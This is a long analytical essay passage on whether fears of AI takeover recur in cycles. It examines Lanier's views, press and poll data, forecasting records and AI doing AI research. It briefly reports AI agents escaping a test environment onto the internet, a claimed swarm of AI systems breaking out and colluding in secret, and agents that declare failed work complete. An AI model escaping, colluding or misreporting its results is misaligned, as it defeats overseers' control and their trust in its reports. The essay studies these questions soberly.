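Other writers have reached conclusions close to Lanier's with more evidence. In *Imagining the thinking machine* (2017), Natale and Ballatore studied how *Scientific American* and *New Scientist* wrote about AI up to the mid-1970s. They collected about 1,240 articles from the first and 600 from the second, and read about 100 from each closely. The magazines' writers often described machines in human terms. In 1971, *New Scientist* used the headline "Japanese Robot Has Real Feeling" for a robot with a sense of touch. The writers also tended to present current failures as successes to come. One had no doubt in 1964 that a single computer would control traffic in the busier parts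 of cities within twenty years.

An earlier scholar had blamed journalists for the story and credited computer scientists with resisting it. Natale and Ballatore found that leading AI researchers wrote much of it themselves, which supports Lanier's claim that it came from inside the field. However, their evidence comes from two magazines and concerns machines that think, not machines that take over.

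They also found that the idea had critics from the beginning. In 1951 the physicist Louis Ridenour calculated that a vacuum-tube machine as complex as the brain would need a skyscraper to house it and Niagara Falls to power and cool it. Natale and Ballatore argue that such disputes kept the idea alive by giving it attention and space, as they do in parapsychology. If they are right, Lanier's essay helped to sustain the conversation he wanted to end, since it drew in eighteen more people and Musk's deleted comment.

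The comparison with religion is older than Lanier's essay. In 2008 Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, gave the name "Apocalyptic AI" to writing in which thinking machines fulfil religious dreams of purity, perfection and immortality. Natale and Ballatore call these beliefs dystopian, but the word doesn't suit stories that end in computer-generated heavens. Geraci's examples included Moravec and Kurzweil, and his comparison fits them better than it fits Hawking, who did not promise salvation.

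The anthropologist Beth Singler did fieldwork among transhumanists and people who expect superintelligence. In a 2019 article, she described existential hope and existential despair as responses to the same imagined future. One person may feel both. In *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, a review of a book by Adam Becker, Henry Farrell (2025) notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky's ambitions for humanity include perfect health and immortality. Yudkowsky also co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This overlap is good evidence that hope and fear about AI are closely related, as Lanier said, though anyone would also expect it if the technology really were very powerful.

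### What the origin of a belief can show

Lanier observes that talk of superintelligence resembles religion and concludes that it is a superstition. The resemblance does not establish this, because similar ideas can arise independently, and a belief that comes from a bad source can still be true. Warnings of nuclear war also describe a sudden end to civilisation, but the missiles are real.

Natale and Ballatore avoid the mistake. They follow the communications scholar Vincent Mosco, who holds that myths "are not true or false, but living or dead". They also accept the principle of symmetry from the sociology of science, which holds that the same kinds of cause should explain true beliefs and false ones. Films and religious longing might therefore explain why some people fear AI, and professional pride or a salary might explain why others don't, but we can't tell from either explanation who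 is right.

The origin of a belief is sometimes relevant, though. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) discusses arguments that use the evolutionary origins of our values to question whether those values are justified. The same reasoning applies to other beliefs. If a nightmare makes a man fear that his plane will crash, his fear is no evidence about the plane, since he would have had the nightmare whether or not the plane was safe. But if a mechanic then finds a cracked bolt, the bolt is evidence of danger, and the origin of the man's fear no longer matters.

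If technologists would believe in superintelligence whatever the facts, because they grew up with stories about it, then their conviction should count for little as evidence. So should the fame of a physicist who repeats the claim. But the argument from badly specified goals doesn't depend on who believes it, so critics have to examine it directly, and Lanier doesn't do so in his essay.

Several of Lanier's conclusions hold without any comparison to religion. AI companies depend on the work of people they don't pay. Recommendations partly create the tastes they are supposed to measure. Limits on dangerous devices are worth having whoever might misuse them. None of these conclusions shows that a takeover is impossible or even unlikely, because a machine that learned everything it knows from people could still act against them.

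### Lanier's later position

Lanier has grown more worried about AI since 2014, though he dislikes the way the danger is usually described. In a Guardian interview in March 2023, he called the question of whether AI will take over the world "ridiculous" and said the danger was that "we die through insanity, essentially", as Frank Landymore reports in *VR Pioneer Warns That AI Could Drive Us All Insane*. Two months later he told the website UnHerd that he was "not anti-doomist" and that people could "confuse ourselves into extinction with our own code". Semafor's *Bottom Line* (2023), a notice for a television interview that September, contradicts what he told UnHerd by summarizing his view as "Humanity has nothing to fear".

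Lanier now describes AI as a form of social collaboration, a giant mash-up of things people have made. His argument, as he told UnHerd, is that nobody can prove whether a machine, or even another person, has inner experience, so people must choose where to put their faith, and they will look after one another better if they put it in people. This is more modest than calling AI a fraud, because it is a claim about which way of thinking is useful. Lanier himself said it was not a matter of absolute truth.

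Lanier used this argument to explain why he had not signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. He said the signatories still treated the technology as an alien entity, and that there is no way to know what regulation would help with such an entity. But people who fear independent machines have proposed specific measures, wise or not, including limits on computing, inspections and tripwires.

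He also compared AI to the Boeing 737 Max, an airliner whose flight-correction software led to two crashes that killed hundreds of people. He blamed the way Boeing sold the system, withheld information about it and trained pilots, rather than the software's basic function. The example only partly supports him, because the software was also badly designed: it acted on readings from a single sensor. Good training would have helped pilots cope with that fault.

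Lanier's main remedy is "data dignity", under which people whose work contributes to an AI's output would get credit and sometimes payment. Existential Hope's *The best AI future nobody is talking about* (2026) quotes him hoping for "new classes of creative people instead of new classes of obsolete people". Payments split evenly could be tiny. If an answer earned one cent and drew equally on a million texts, an author whose text contributed to a million such answers a day would earn one cent a day. Lanier would pay the people whose contributions mattered most, which could make the payments worthwhile, but someone would have to identify those contributions. Anthropic has worked on methods for finding which training data most influenced an answer.

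According to Foresight Institute's *The AI future where humans get paid to be creative*, a summary of the same podcast from May 2026, he thinks a universal basic income would be unstable. He also proposes an approach to AI safety inspired by multi-factor authentication, which requires more than one proof of identity. In November 2026 the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *傑倫·拉尼爾警告：矽谷AI恐陷成癮危機 重蹈社群媒體舊路* that he still objected to treating chatbots as a new species. It added that he feared companies would make chatbots addictive, as they had made social media, and that he doubted promises of great abundance.

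Lanier works for Microsoft, which has a stake in this debate. In *StarTalk*, a talk-show transcript by Pangambam (2026), he explains that Microsoft lets him criticise the company as long as he makes clear that he isn't speaking for it. His views don't obviously serve its interests. Microsoft might welcome his view that AI is no alien menace, but it would have to pay for data dignity.

In 2026, Lanier has argued most strongly for human responsibility. However autonomous an AI may be, he says in *Society cannot function if no one is accountable for AI* (2026), a TechRadar article reprinted by SoylentNews, "some human has to be responsible for what it does". Accounts of the attack that summer on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, illustrate his concern. Chris Hedges, in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026), describes more than 1,000 AI systems that broke out, colluded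 in secret and developed goals of their own. Cal Newport, in *superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* (2026), instead describes negligence by OpenAI, which took a common kind of AI agent, added dangerous features and removed restrictions. Newport compares this to sending a fleet of experimental cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing.

People can be responsible for AI agents that nobody controls, just as a haulier who sends out a lorry with bad brakes is responsible if it runs out of control. Lanier is right that calling the agents a swarm with its own goals can make people forget who released them. But identifying those people does not stop the agents, and courts can hold anyone to account only while humans still run the courts.

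## Whether the alarm comes in cycles, and what that would show

In Lanier's view, people keep having much the same argument about machines taking over. If he is right, it is reasonable to ask why the warnings of 2014 deserve more attention than earlier ones. The answer depends on whether the alarm really comes in cycles and whether a cycle would tell us anything about the danger.

Alarm about computers could recur at a fixed interval, which would make the next wave predictable. It could also recur irregularly, flaring up when something such as an impressive new machine sets it off and then fading for decades, or it could keep rising. A fixed interval would suggest that people become alarmed regardless of what machines can do, while irregular or rising alarm might be a response to the machines themselves.

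### The electronic brains of 1946

At the unveiling of the ENIAC computer in February 1946, a mathematician pressed a button in front of reporters and the machine added 5,000 numbers in a second. It then took 20 seconds to calculate the path of a shell that would have needed 30 seconds to reach its target. Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, studied 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles about the machine from 1946 and 1947. She worked mostly from the headlines, sorting the nouns, adjectives and verbs used to describe it.

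Newspapers in 1946 called ENIAC a brain, a robot, a wizard and a child. One Philadelphia newspaper announced that the "30-Ton Electronic Brain" thought faster than Einstein, and the New York Post's headline began "It Won't Mind the Baby - Yet". The Los Alamos Times called it a "mathematical Frankenstein" in a sentence that admired it for doing in one stride, and without mistakes, what would take a human brain countless days. None of the headlines that Martin reproduces warns that the machine might take control. The coverage was mostly awed, but it spread the idea that machines think, which many later fears relied on.

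The people who built and tested the machines objected. The War Department cautioned that ENIAC did not replace creative thinking. John Mauchly, one of its inventors, told a high school student that a calculating machine could do only arithmetic, so the country would need more people trained in mathematics. The British physicist Douglas Hartree complained to a London newspaper about its headline "An Electronic Brain", and the editors printed his letter under the heading "A Misleading Term". Alan Turing, who was designing a British computer, rejected the idea that it could completely replace the human brain. Five years later he was telling audiences to expect machines to take control at some stage, but only in the distant future.

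Martin concluded that the headlines shaped public attitudes for decades. Later surveys found people describing computers in much the same terms, but films, advertisements and the machines themselves could have had the same effect. The articles she studied came from a court archive that included Mauchly's own papers, so they may over-represent the coverage that interested him.

### Monsters, tools and jobs

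WHIRLWIND, a US Navy computer, appeared on the American television programme *See It Now* in 1951, and another computer, UNIVAC, took part in CBS's election night broadcast in 1952. Writers often described such computers as monsters, part machine and part mind, with as much fascination as fear.

Much of the fear was about work. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* reports that the historian Charles Yood found boxes of cartoons and articles about office computers in IBM's archives. In one cartoon, an executive tearfully admits to "a sentimental attachment" to the button that does his old job. The fear turned out to be exaggerated. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics studied 20 companies in 1961, only nine of the 2,800 employees affected by a new computer had lost their jobs. Yood warns that this figure is misleading, because some companies moved people to other departments and relied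 on women leaving when they married or became pregnant. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* also describes the 1960s as a decade of intense concern about automation.

Anyone who counts past waves of alarm has to decide whether to include fears of losing jobs to machines, which are very different from fears of losing control of the world to them. Including job fears makes the list much longer, but most of that list has little to do with takeover.

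In 1963 Robert Lee surveyed Americans and found two attitudes to computers. One was that they were useful instruments, and the other was that they were awesome thinking machines that might be smarter than people and were rather frightening. A person's score on one attitude did little to predict their score on the other, so the same person could easily hold both. This matches what Taylor and Dorin found among early writers and is further evidence against Lanier's division into two camps.

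Martin reports that surveys in 1971, 1981 and 1991 still found a significant number of people who held the second attitude. P. R. Morrison repeated the exercise in Australia in 1981 and published the results in 1983. The Australians worried that computers would take jobs and dehumanise life, and could come to control their lives. Attitudes may have become more negative since 1963, or Australians may always have been warier than Americans. Ahl (1976), in *The Best of Creative Computing Volume 1*, had asked whether people saw the computer as monster or saviour, and found most of them "remarkably optimistic" about what it could do for education, law and other fields.

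### Thirty years of The New York Times

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) is the longest continuous measurement of press alarm. Eric Horvitz is the Microsoft research head who told Fortune in 2015 that he did not expect people to lose control of AI. He and Ethan Fast collected every New York Times article published from January 1986 to the spring of 2016, more than three million in total. They then picked out the paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", of which there were more than 8,000. Three paid online workers rated how optimistic each paragraph was about AI and noted which hopes or concerns from a fixed list it expressed, if any.

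Discussion of AI fell during the AI winter that began in 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Fast and Horvitz were unsure why it rose, but noted that the increase followed a revival of neural networks and a front-page story about the Asilomar meeting of 2009. Throughout the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. But the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. Worry that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988 and then declined.

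The tripling rests on only 231 mentions of loss of control, fewer than eight a year. Because mentions were so rare, Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph if even one of the three workers who read it had marked the concern. They tested this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, and found that 81% of the paragraphs it selected did express the concern. Requiring two votes would have removed the errors but missed 41% of the genuine cases. The rise is probably real, since a program trained on the same paragraphs found a similar rise in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, although the program would have learned any mistakes the workers had made.

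Hawking and Musk also contributed to the rise. A 2015 article that Fast and Horvitz quote explains why the two men were worried. A newspaper report of a famous person's fear adds to the count whether or not readers share that fear.

Fast and Horvitz could not extend the analysis back to 1946. For 1956 to 1986 they had only short summaries of articles, and just 40 of those mentioned AI, the earliest in 1977.

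Press attention has grown further since their study ended. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) finds that few Wall Street Journal articles before 2016 were about the risks of AI, and that the subject has been prominent since. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) cites five studies that found a sharp rise in news about AI in general.

Most of these risks do not involve a takeover. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), journalists increasingly mention inequality, surveillance and bias, though they still promote the technology. The same review cites a study of Chinese state-aligned media that found almost no discussion of risk, so the alarm is not worldwide. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes work by Gilardi and colleagues that divides AI news into four narratives, only one of which is existential risk.

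### Chauvet's 30-year cycle

*The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) makes the clearest claim of a regular cycle, with peaks at about 1958, 1988 and 2018. Each time, researchers announced dramatic successes, philosophers criticised their claims, and unexpected difficulties followed.

Around 1958, successes in artificial intelligence included the Perceptron, an early neural network, and Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of a famous logic textbook. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus answered that such results were little help in understanding human thought. By 1988 neural networks had become popular again, and Dreyfus and his brother Stuart criticised the field again. In 2018 the psychologist Gary Marcus listed ten obstacles facing deep learning, including its need for huge amounts of data and its trouble telling causes from correlations.

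Chauvet's cycle is about whether AI works. Dreyfus and Marcus complained that machines could do much less than their makers said, which is nearly the opposite of warning that machines will take over. Even if the cycle is real, it does not show that fear of machines returns every thirty years.

It is also weak evidence of a cycle in AI research. Three peaks give only two intervals, and someone free to choose the peaks can usually find two intervals that match. The dates are also imprecise. Chauvet assigns Dreyfus's first attack to the 1958 round, but it appeared in 1965, and the book that Chauvet says finished off the Perceptron came out in 1969. AI has improved very quickly since 2018, so stagnation did not follow the third peak.

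### Opinion polls since 1987

Few polls have asked the same question over many years, as Our World in Data points out. The longest comparison is in Monmouth University Poll (2023), which asked Americans whether computers with artificial intelligence would do society more good than harm, repeating a question another firm had asked in 1987.

| Year | More good than harm | About equal | More harm than good |
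|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 20% | 29% | 39% |
| 2015 | 11% | 43% | 42% |
| 2023 | 9% | 46% | 41% |

The share expecting mostly good fell by more than half, while the share expecting mostly harm hardly moved. But the share who were at least somewhat worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race rose from 44% in 2015 to 55% in January 2023. People who had heard a lot about recent AI developments were about as worried as those who had heard little or nothing, so news coverage may not explain the increase.

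From 2023 onwards, the polling firm YouGov repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race. The table gives the share who were very or somewhat concerned.

| When | Concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

The second figure is from YouGov (2023), MarketingProfs reported the third, and the last two are from YouGov (2025). Concern fell for well over a year and then mostly came back. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) shows the same pattern on a different question. The share of Americans who said AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Other measures have risen and then levelled off. In YouGov's polls, the share expecting AI to affect society badly rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47%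 in June 2025, and was 46% in spring 2026 (YouGov, 2026). Pew Research Center (2026) found 52% more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 50% a year before, a change within the margin of error.

Polls in 2026 give very different pictures of how many people fear extinction:

- 27% of registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, according to Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.
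- 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of it in a Politico poll described in Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*
- 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Most of the difference probably comes from the wording, since people can be concerned about something without thinking it likely. Many respondents may also lack settled views. In a poll reported by Android Central (2025), most Americans thought AI would destroy humanity one day, yet 61% said it would probably never surpass human intelligence. The two answers are consistent if respondents expect other people to misuse AI, but few can have worked this out while answering the poll.

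The fear is also shallow. Jain found that only 6% of voters ranked AI among their top two issues. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, 41% were concerned, so some of the worry may be about technology in general. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI will act on its own to harm people and want to slow it down, but very few want to stop it completely.

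### Which pattern fits

These measurements don't support a regular cycle. A list of only well-known warnings might consist of Butler's letter of 1863, Čapek's play of 1920, Turing's talks of 1951, Wiener's article of 1960, Vinge's prediction of 1993, Joy's essay of 2000, and Hawking's and Musk's warnings of 2014. The gaps between them are 57, 31, 9, 33, 7 and 14 years. A different choice of texts would give different gaps, but no obvious choice makes them equal.

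The evidence fits an alarm that recurred irregularly until about 2009 and has risen since then, apart from a dip in 2024 and early 2025. Several of the waves followed new machines or advances in research. The headlines of 1946 came after ENIAC, for example, and the rise in the 2010s came after better neural networks. This suggests that people respond to what machines can do, or at least to what they read about it. The conclusion is tentative for the years before 1986, because there is no continuous measure of the alarm for that period, and nearly all the later figures are American.

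### The case for discounting the alarm

Alarm that recurs irregularly could still be false every time. Ben Landau-Taylor's April 2026 essay in Palladium, *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, makes the fullest case for treating the fear of AI as a recurring false alarm. He describes a series of predictions that technology was about to destroy civilisation. After the First World War, people expected bombers and poison gas to destroy it. They later feared nuclear fallout, overpopulation, pollution, the exhaustion of raw materials, nuclear winter and global warming, and now they fear AI.

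He argues that the predictions that become popular spread in much the same way. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound. Some of them then describe vividly how it could happen within a decade or two, using looser assumptions that they are careful to state. Activists, journalists and novelists drop the qualifications. People wait twenty or thirty years for the catastrophe and then lose interest, though no one has refuted the original argument.

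In his view, the unjustified step is from "possible in principle" to "happening soon". He points out that AI researchers who make this step tend to protect themselves with qualifications. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025, gives 2027 as only the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, with median estimates from 2028 to 2032. Yudkowsky avoids giving dates, so events can never prove him wrong about timing.

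This is a good reason to distrust confident claims that catastrophe is near, but a weaker reason to distrust warnings that depend on a condition. An engineer who says that a bridge will collapse under a heavy enough lorry has not given a date either, but anyone can check the claim by examining the bridge.

Several of Landau-Taylor's examples are also not simply false alarms. He counts pollution among the failed prophecies, but writes that most wealthy countries made industry clean up its waste in the 1970s and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. If warnings helped bring this about, the lack of a disaster is a reason to listen to warnings. He also quotes the British politician Stanley Baldwin, who said in 1932 that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. European civilisation survived the Second World War, but bombers destroyed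 much of London, Dresden and Tokyo.

The essay does not show that people have often raised false alarms about AI in particular. Landau-Taylor thinks earlier waves of excitement about AI hardly reached beyond specialists and futurists, and that the public became afraid only after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The Monmouth figures for 2015 suggest that this date is too late. But if he is right, the public can learn only from false alarms about other things. By his rule that people lose interest after twenty or thirty years, they would lose interest in AI between 2042 and 2052, whether or not it was dangerous.

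Landau-Taylor accepts most of this. He writes that people should judge each prediction on its own reasoning, and that technology's destructive power does grow over time. He wants readers to demand a complete argument before they believe the latest prophecy, and Hawking and Musk did not give one in most of their 2014 statements.

The psychologist Amy Orben's *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) examines more ordinary fears, that novels, radio and smartphones were harming people, especially the young. Politicians and parents ask psychologists to investigate each new technology. The psychologists have no general theory to build on, so they start over each time, and the public moves on to the next technology before they have settled anything. ITIF, the think tank that gave its Luddite Award to AI "alarmists", presents her work in *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media,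 With Amy Orben* (2020) as a study of "predictable cycles" that "fear mongers" set off.

Orben instead writes in her abstract that the cycle is harmful because it slows down the policies needed to make sure technologies benefit society. She wants research that answers the worries sooner, and *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* quotes her warning that psychologists help to keep the panics going. AI takeover differs from her examples because researchers can't compare worlds with and without a superintelligence. They can compare teenagers who use smartphones a lot with those who don't, and according to the online magazine Future, her own comparisons found an effect on well-being about as small as that of eating potatoes.

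*When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* cites research on similar cycles, called "privacy panic cycles", in which people objected to inventions such as portable cameras and later accepted them. But people can accept a technology because they have got used to the harm. The fact that few people now mind being photographed by strangers does not show that the early objections were unfounded.

The bluntest version of the argument is a Genetic Literacy Project article that says the tech apocalypse "never arrives". This was bound to be true of any apocalypse that would kill everyone, because nobody would have been left to publish the article if one had happened.

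### What earlier writers predicted, and by when

A false alarm is a prediction that failed, so it helps to look at what the people who wrote about machine takeover actually predicted.

| Writer | Prediction | By when | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 | Machines will be supreme | "A question of time" | Not tested |
| Turing, 1951 | Machines will take control | At some stage, perhaps centuries away | Not tested |
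| Wiener, 1960 | Disaster if a machine that nobody can stop has the wrong purpose | No date | Not tested on that scale |
| Good, 1965 | People will probably build an ultraintelligent machine | 2000 | Wrong |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence, then the end of the human era | 2023, and soon after | First date missed |
| De Garis, 2005 | A war over whether to build godlike machines | This century | Not tested |
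| Hawking, 2014 | Full AI "could" end the human race | No date | Not tested |

Only Good and Vinge gave dates that have passed, and both dates were for when very intelligent machines would exist. Good was looking forward to them. Vinge may have been wrong by only a few years, and he had said he would be surprised if they arrived after 2030. The clearest failures are therefore about timing, and they do not show what such a machine would do if someone built it.

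Optimists made the same mistake. *Conjoined Twins*, a history of early AI, describes how Edmund Berkeley, a former insurance executive, predicted in 1949 that computers would soon match the human brain. He also expected them to translate languages, recognise speech and provide psychological therapy. Software now does all three, but it took many decades. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, finds that people have announced an imminent revolution of thinking machines throughout AI's seventy-year history, often in apocalyptic tones. This is a good reason to add years to any forecast, hopeful or fearful. But late predictions can still come true, as the one about machine translation did.

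### How much alarm proves

Suppose that people become alarmed about nearly every powerful new technology, 95% of the time when it is truly dangerous and 90% of the time when it is not. Suppose also that one such technology in twenty is dangerous. Out of 10,000 technologies, 500 would be dangerous, and 475 of these would cause alarm. Another 9,500 would be harmless, but 8,550 of them would cause alarm too. The chance that an alarming technology is dangerous is therefore 475 out of 9,025, or about 5.3%. Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

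(0.95 × 0.05) ÷ (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.053

The alarm has raised the probability of danger only from 5% to 5.3%, so the fact that many people are afraid of AI is, on its own, almost no evidence that it is dangerous. Nor does the fact that people are always afraid of something show that AI is safe. A smoke detector that goes off every morning is no evidence either way about a fire. With these figures, silence would be more informative than alarm. Only 25 dangerous technologies and 950 harmless ones cause no alarm, so the chance of danger when nobody is worried is about 2.6%.

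The figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the 90%. If people became alarmed about only 30% of harmless technologies, alarm would raise the probability from 5% to about 14%. Landau-Taylor lists several frightening scenarios that never became popular, such as runaway nanotechnology and accidents at particle accelerators, so the public does not panic about everything. He thinks the public chooses its fears by how well they work as stories and how skilful the activists are. If so, people would still become alarmed about harmless and dangerous technologies at similar rates, and alarm would still be weak evidence of danger.

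### How much past safety proves

Counting the earlier waves that did no harm might seem more useful. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating how likely something is to happen next time from how often it has happened so far. If it has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the estimate is:

(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

Suppose there have been five waves of alarm about thinking machines and none has ended in catastrophe. Then *s* is 0 and *n* is 5, and the chance of catastrophe in the next wave is 1/7, or about 14%. The rule follows from assuming at the start that every chance *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After five harmless waves, each value of *p* is weighted in proportion to (1 − *p*)⁵, and the weighted average is (1/42) ÷ (1/6), which is 1/7.

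A one-in-seven chance of catastrophe is not reassuring, so the rule doesn't help anyone who wants to dismiss the alarm by pointing to five earlier ones. But the 14% is no reason for alarm either, because most of it comes from the starting assumption. Before the first wave, the rule puts the chance of catastrophe at one half, which few people would accept. Someone who started at 5%, the figure the rule gives after 18 harmless cases, would be at 4% after five more. The number of waves also depends on which alarms are counted. Including every panic about computers and jobs might bring it to twenty, and the rule would then give 1/22, or 4.5%.

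The calculation works only if the waves of alarm are alike, as throws of the same die are. ENIAC could not pursue a goal, copy itself or send a message, so it could not have taken over in 1946, however frightened people were. Its harmlessness is very weak evidence about the safety of AI agents that can do all three.

A further problem arises if the catastrophe is extinction, because nobody could have recorded a fatal wave. Suppose each wave had an even chance of killing everyone. Humanity would survive all five only once in 32 times, but the survivors would look back on five harmless waves, just as they would if there had never been any danger. Philosophers disagree about how far this weakens the evidence, since people are still more likely to survive when the danger is small. The problem does not arise in the same way for a takeover that leaves people alive, or for smaller disasters and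 near misses, because people live to record them. Those events are therefore a better guide to the danger than humanity's survival so far.

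## The 2014 warnings compared with events since

By December 2026 there were near misses to examine, and enough time had passed to check three claims from 2014. Musk made the only one with a date, forecasting "something seriously dangerous" within five years, or ten at most. Hawking told the BBC that full AI would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate. Both men also thought people might be unable to control such a system.

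### Musk's two deadlines

Musk wrote his comment in November 2014, so his deadlines fell in November 2019 and November 2024. He said he was not talking about narrow AI, and the fuller text in *Musk on AGI Timeframes* mentions bad "digital superintelligences" escaping into the internet. On a strict reading, then, the forecast would be confirmed if a general-purpose AI escaped its makers and did grave harm, or came close to it, by either deadline. If none did, that would count against the forecast.

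On this reading, the forecast failed at both deadlines. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, OpenAI's 2019 language model, GPT-2, could barely write a coherent paragraph. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in March 2024 the company's Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. The first event that looks much like Musk's description came in July 2026, 20 months after the later deadline, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and onto the internet. The agents were not superintelligent, and they did little damage.

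If Musk's warning is read loosely, to cover any serious harm in which software played a part, the two Boeing 737 Max crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 would have proved him right before the first deadline. But the flight software in those aircraft was very far from general AI. Software faults had also killed people long before 2014, so predicting more such deaths took no foresight.

The word "risk" allows an even looser reading. Musk wrote that the risk of something dangerous happening was in the five-year timeframe, which may mean only that such an event would become possible. In that case, ten years without one could not prove him wrong, and a supporter could cite the thousands of people who signed the pause letter of March 2023 as proof that the risk had arrived.

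The Brier score is a standard way to grade forecasts, and lower scores are better. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

| Probability Musk may have had in mind | Score if the event did not happen | Score if it did |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

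On the strict reading, the event did not happen. Musk never stated how probable he thought it was, and the lower that probability, the better his forecast scores. His tone suggests it was high. He also set an outer time limit and insisted that he was not "crying wolf", so it is fairest to call the forecast wrong.

That does not vindicate everyone who disagreed with Musk. Byron Reese, writing in *Entrepreneur*, responded to Musk's comment by saying that the kind of AI people see in films was a century or more away. Nothing that happened by 2019 gave Reese reason to change his mind, but a wait that long looks much less likely now that AI agents can work for hours without help.

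### Forecasters who expected too little

People predicting when machines would think have usually been too early over the long history of AI, but in the last two years most have been too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckoned that anyone who expected what the leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

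| What forecasters predicted | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
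| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd chose which forecasts to include, and he had a reason to like this result because he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. But he called his own estimate that AI had only a 7% chance of solving such a mathematical problem by the end of 2027 "woefully off". He also admitted that his forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 might turn out too high.

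Most of these forecasts are about test scores and sales. Forecasters did much better on the wider economy. They expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there has been none. The failed forecasts weaken the argument that people will have plenty of time to respond, since many who make it were relying on slower progress than has occurred. They don't make Musk's forecast any better, because none of the forecasts was about danger.

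### How much AI research AI now does

Hawking's claim was about full AI, which most researchers think does not exist yet, so nobody can test it directly. But present systems can provide evidence of whether AI is developing as he described. His claim would gain support if AI did a growing share of AI research and progress kept speeding up as a result. Steady or slowing progress, even with AI doing most of the research, would be evidence against it.

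In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The company's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic said this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

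Claude is also good at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

In a freer test, a group of Claude agents worked on how a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of it, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the agents' solution did not work as well on full-sized models.

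AI is weakest at choosing problems and judging results. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took research questions from two teams that had submitted papers to a leading AI conference but not yet published them. They gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 each question, six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing for experiments. The original researchers then graded the agent's papers as conference submissions. The agent had done all the engineering without help, but the researchers rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

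The agent understood the questions and proposed much the same approaches as the researchers. It then tested its ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the work, it added caveats instead of changing its approach. It used less than half of its budget on each project. A model from another company failed in nearly all the same ways.

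Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew that an AI had written them, and stronger models have come out since. But the same weakness appears elsewhere. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of the field, cites tests of ten models in which 641 of 849 failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete. AI systems that cannot tell when an experiment has failed need someone to check their work, and for now that job falls largely to people.

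### Whether progress has sped up

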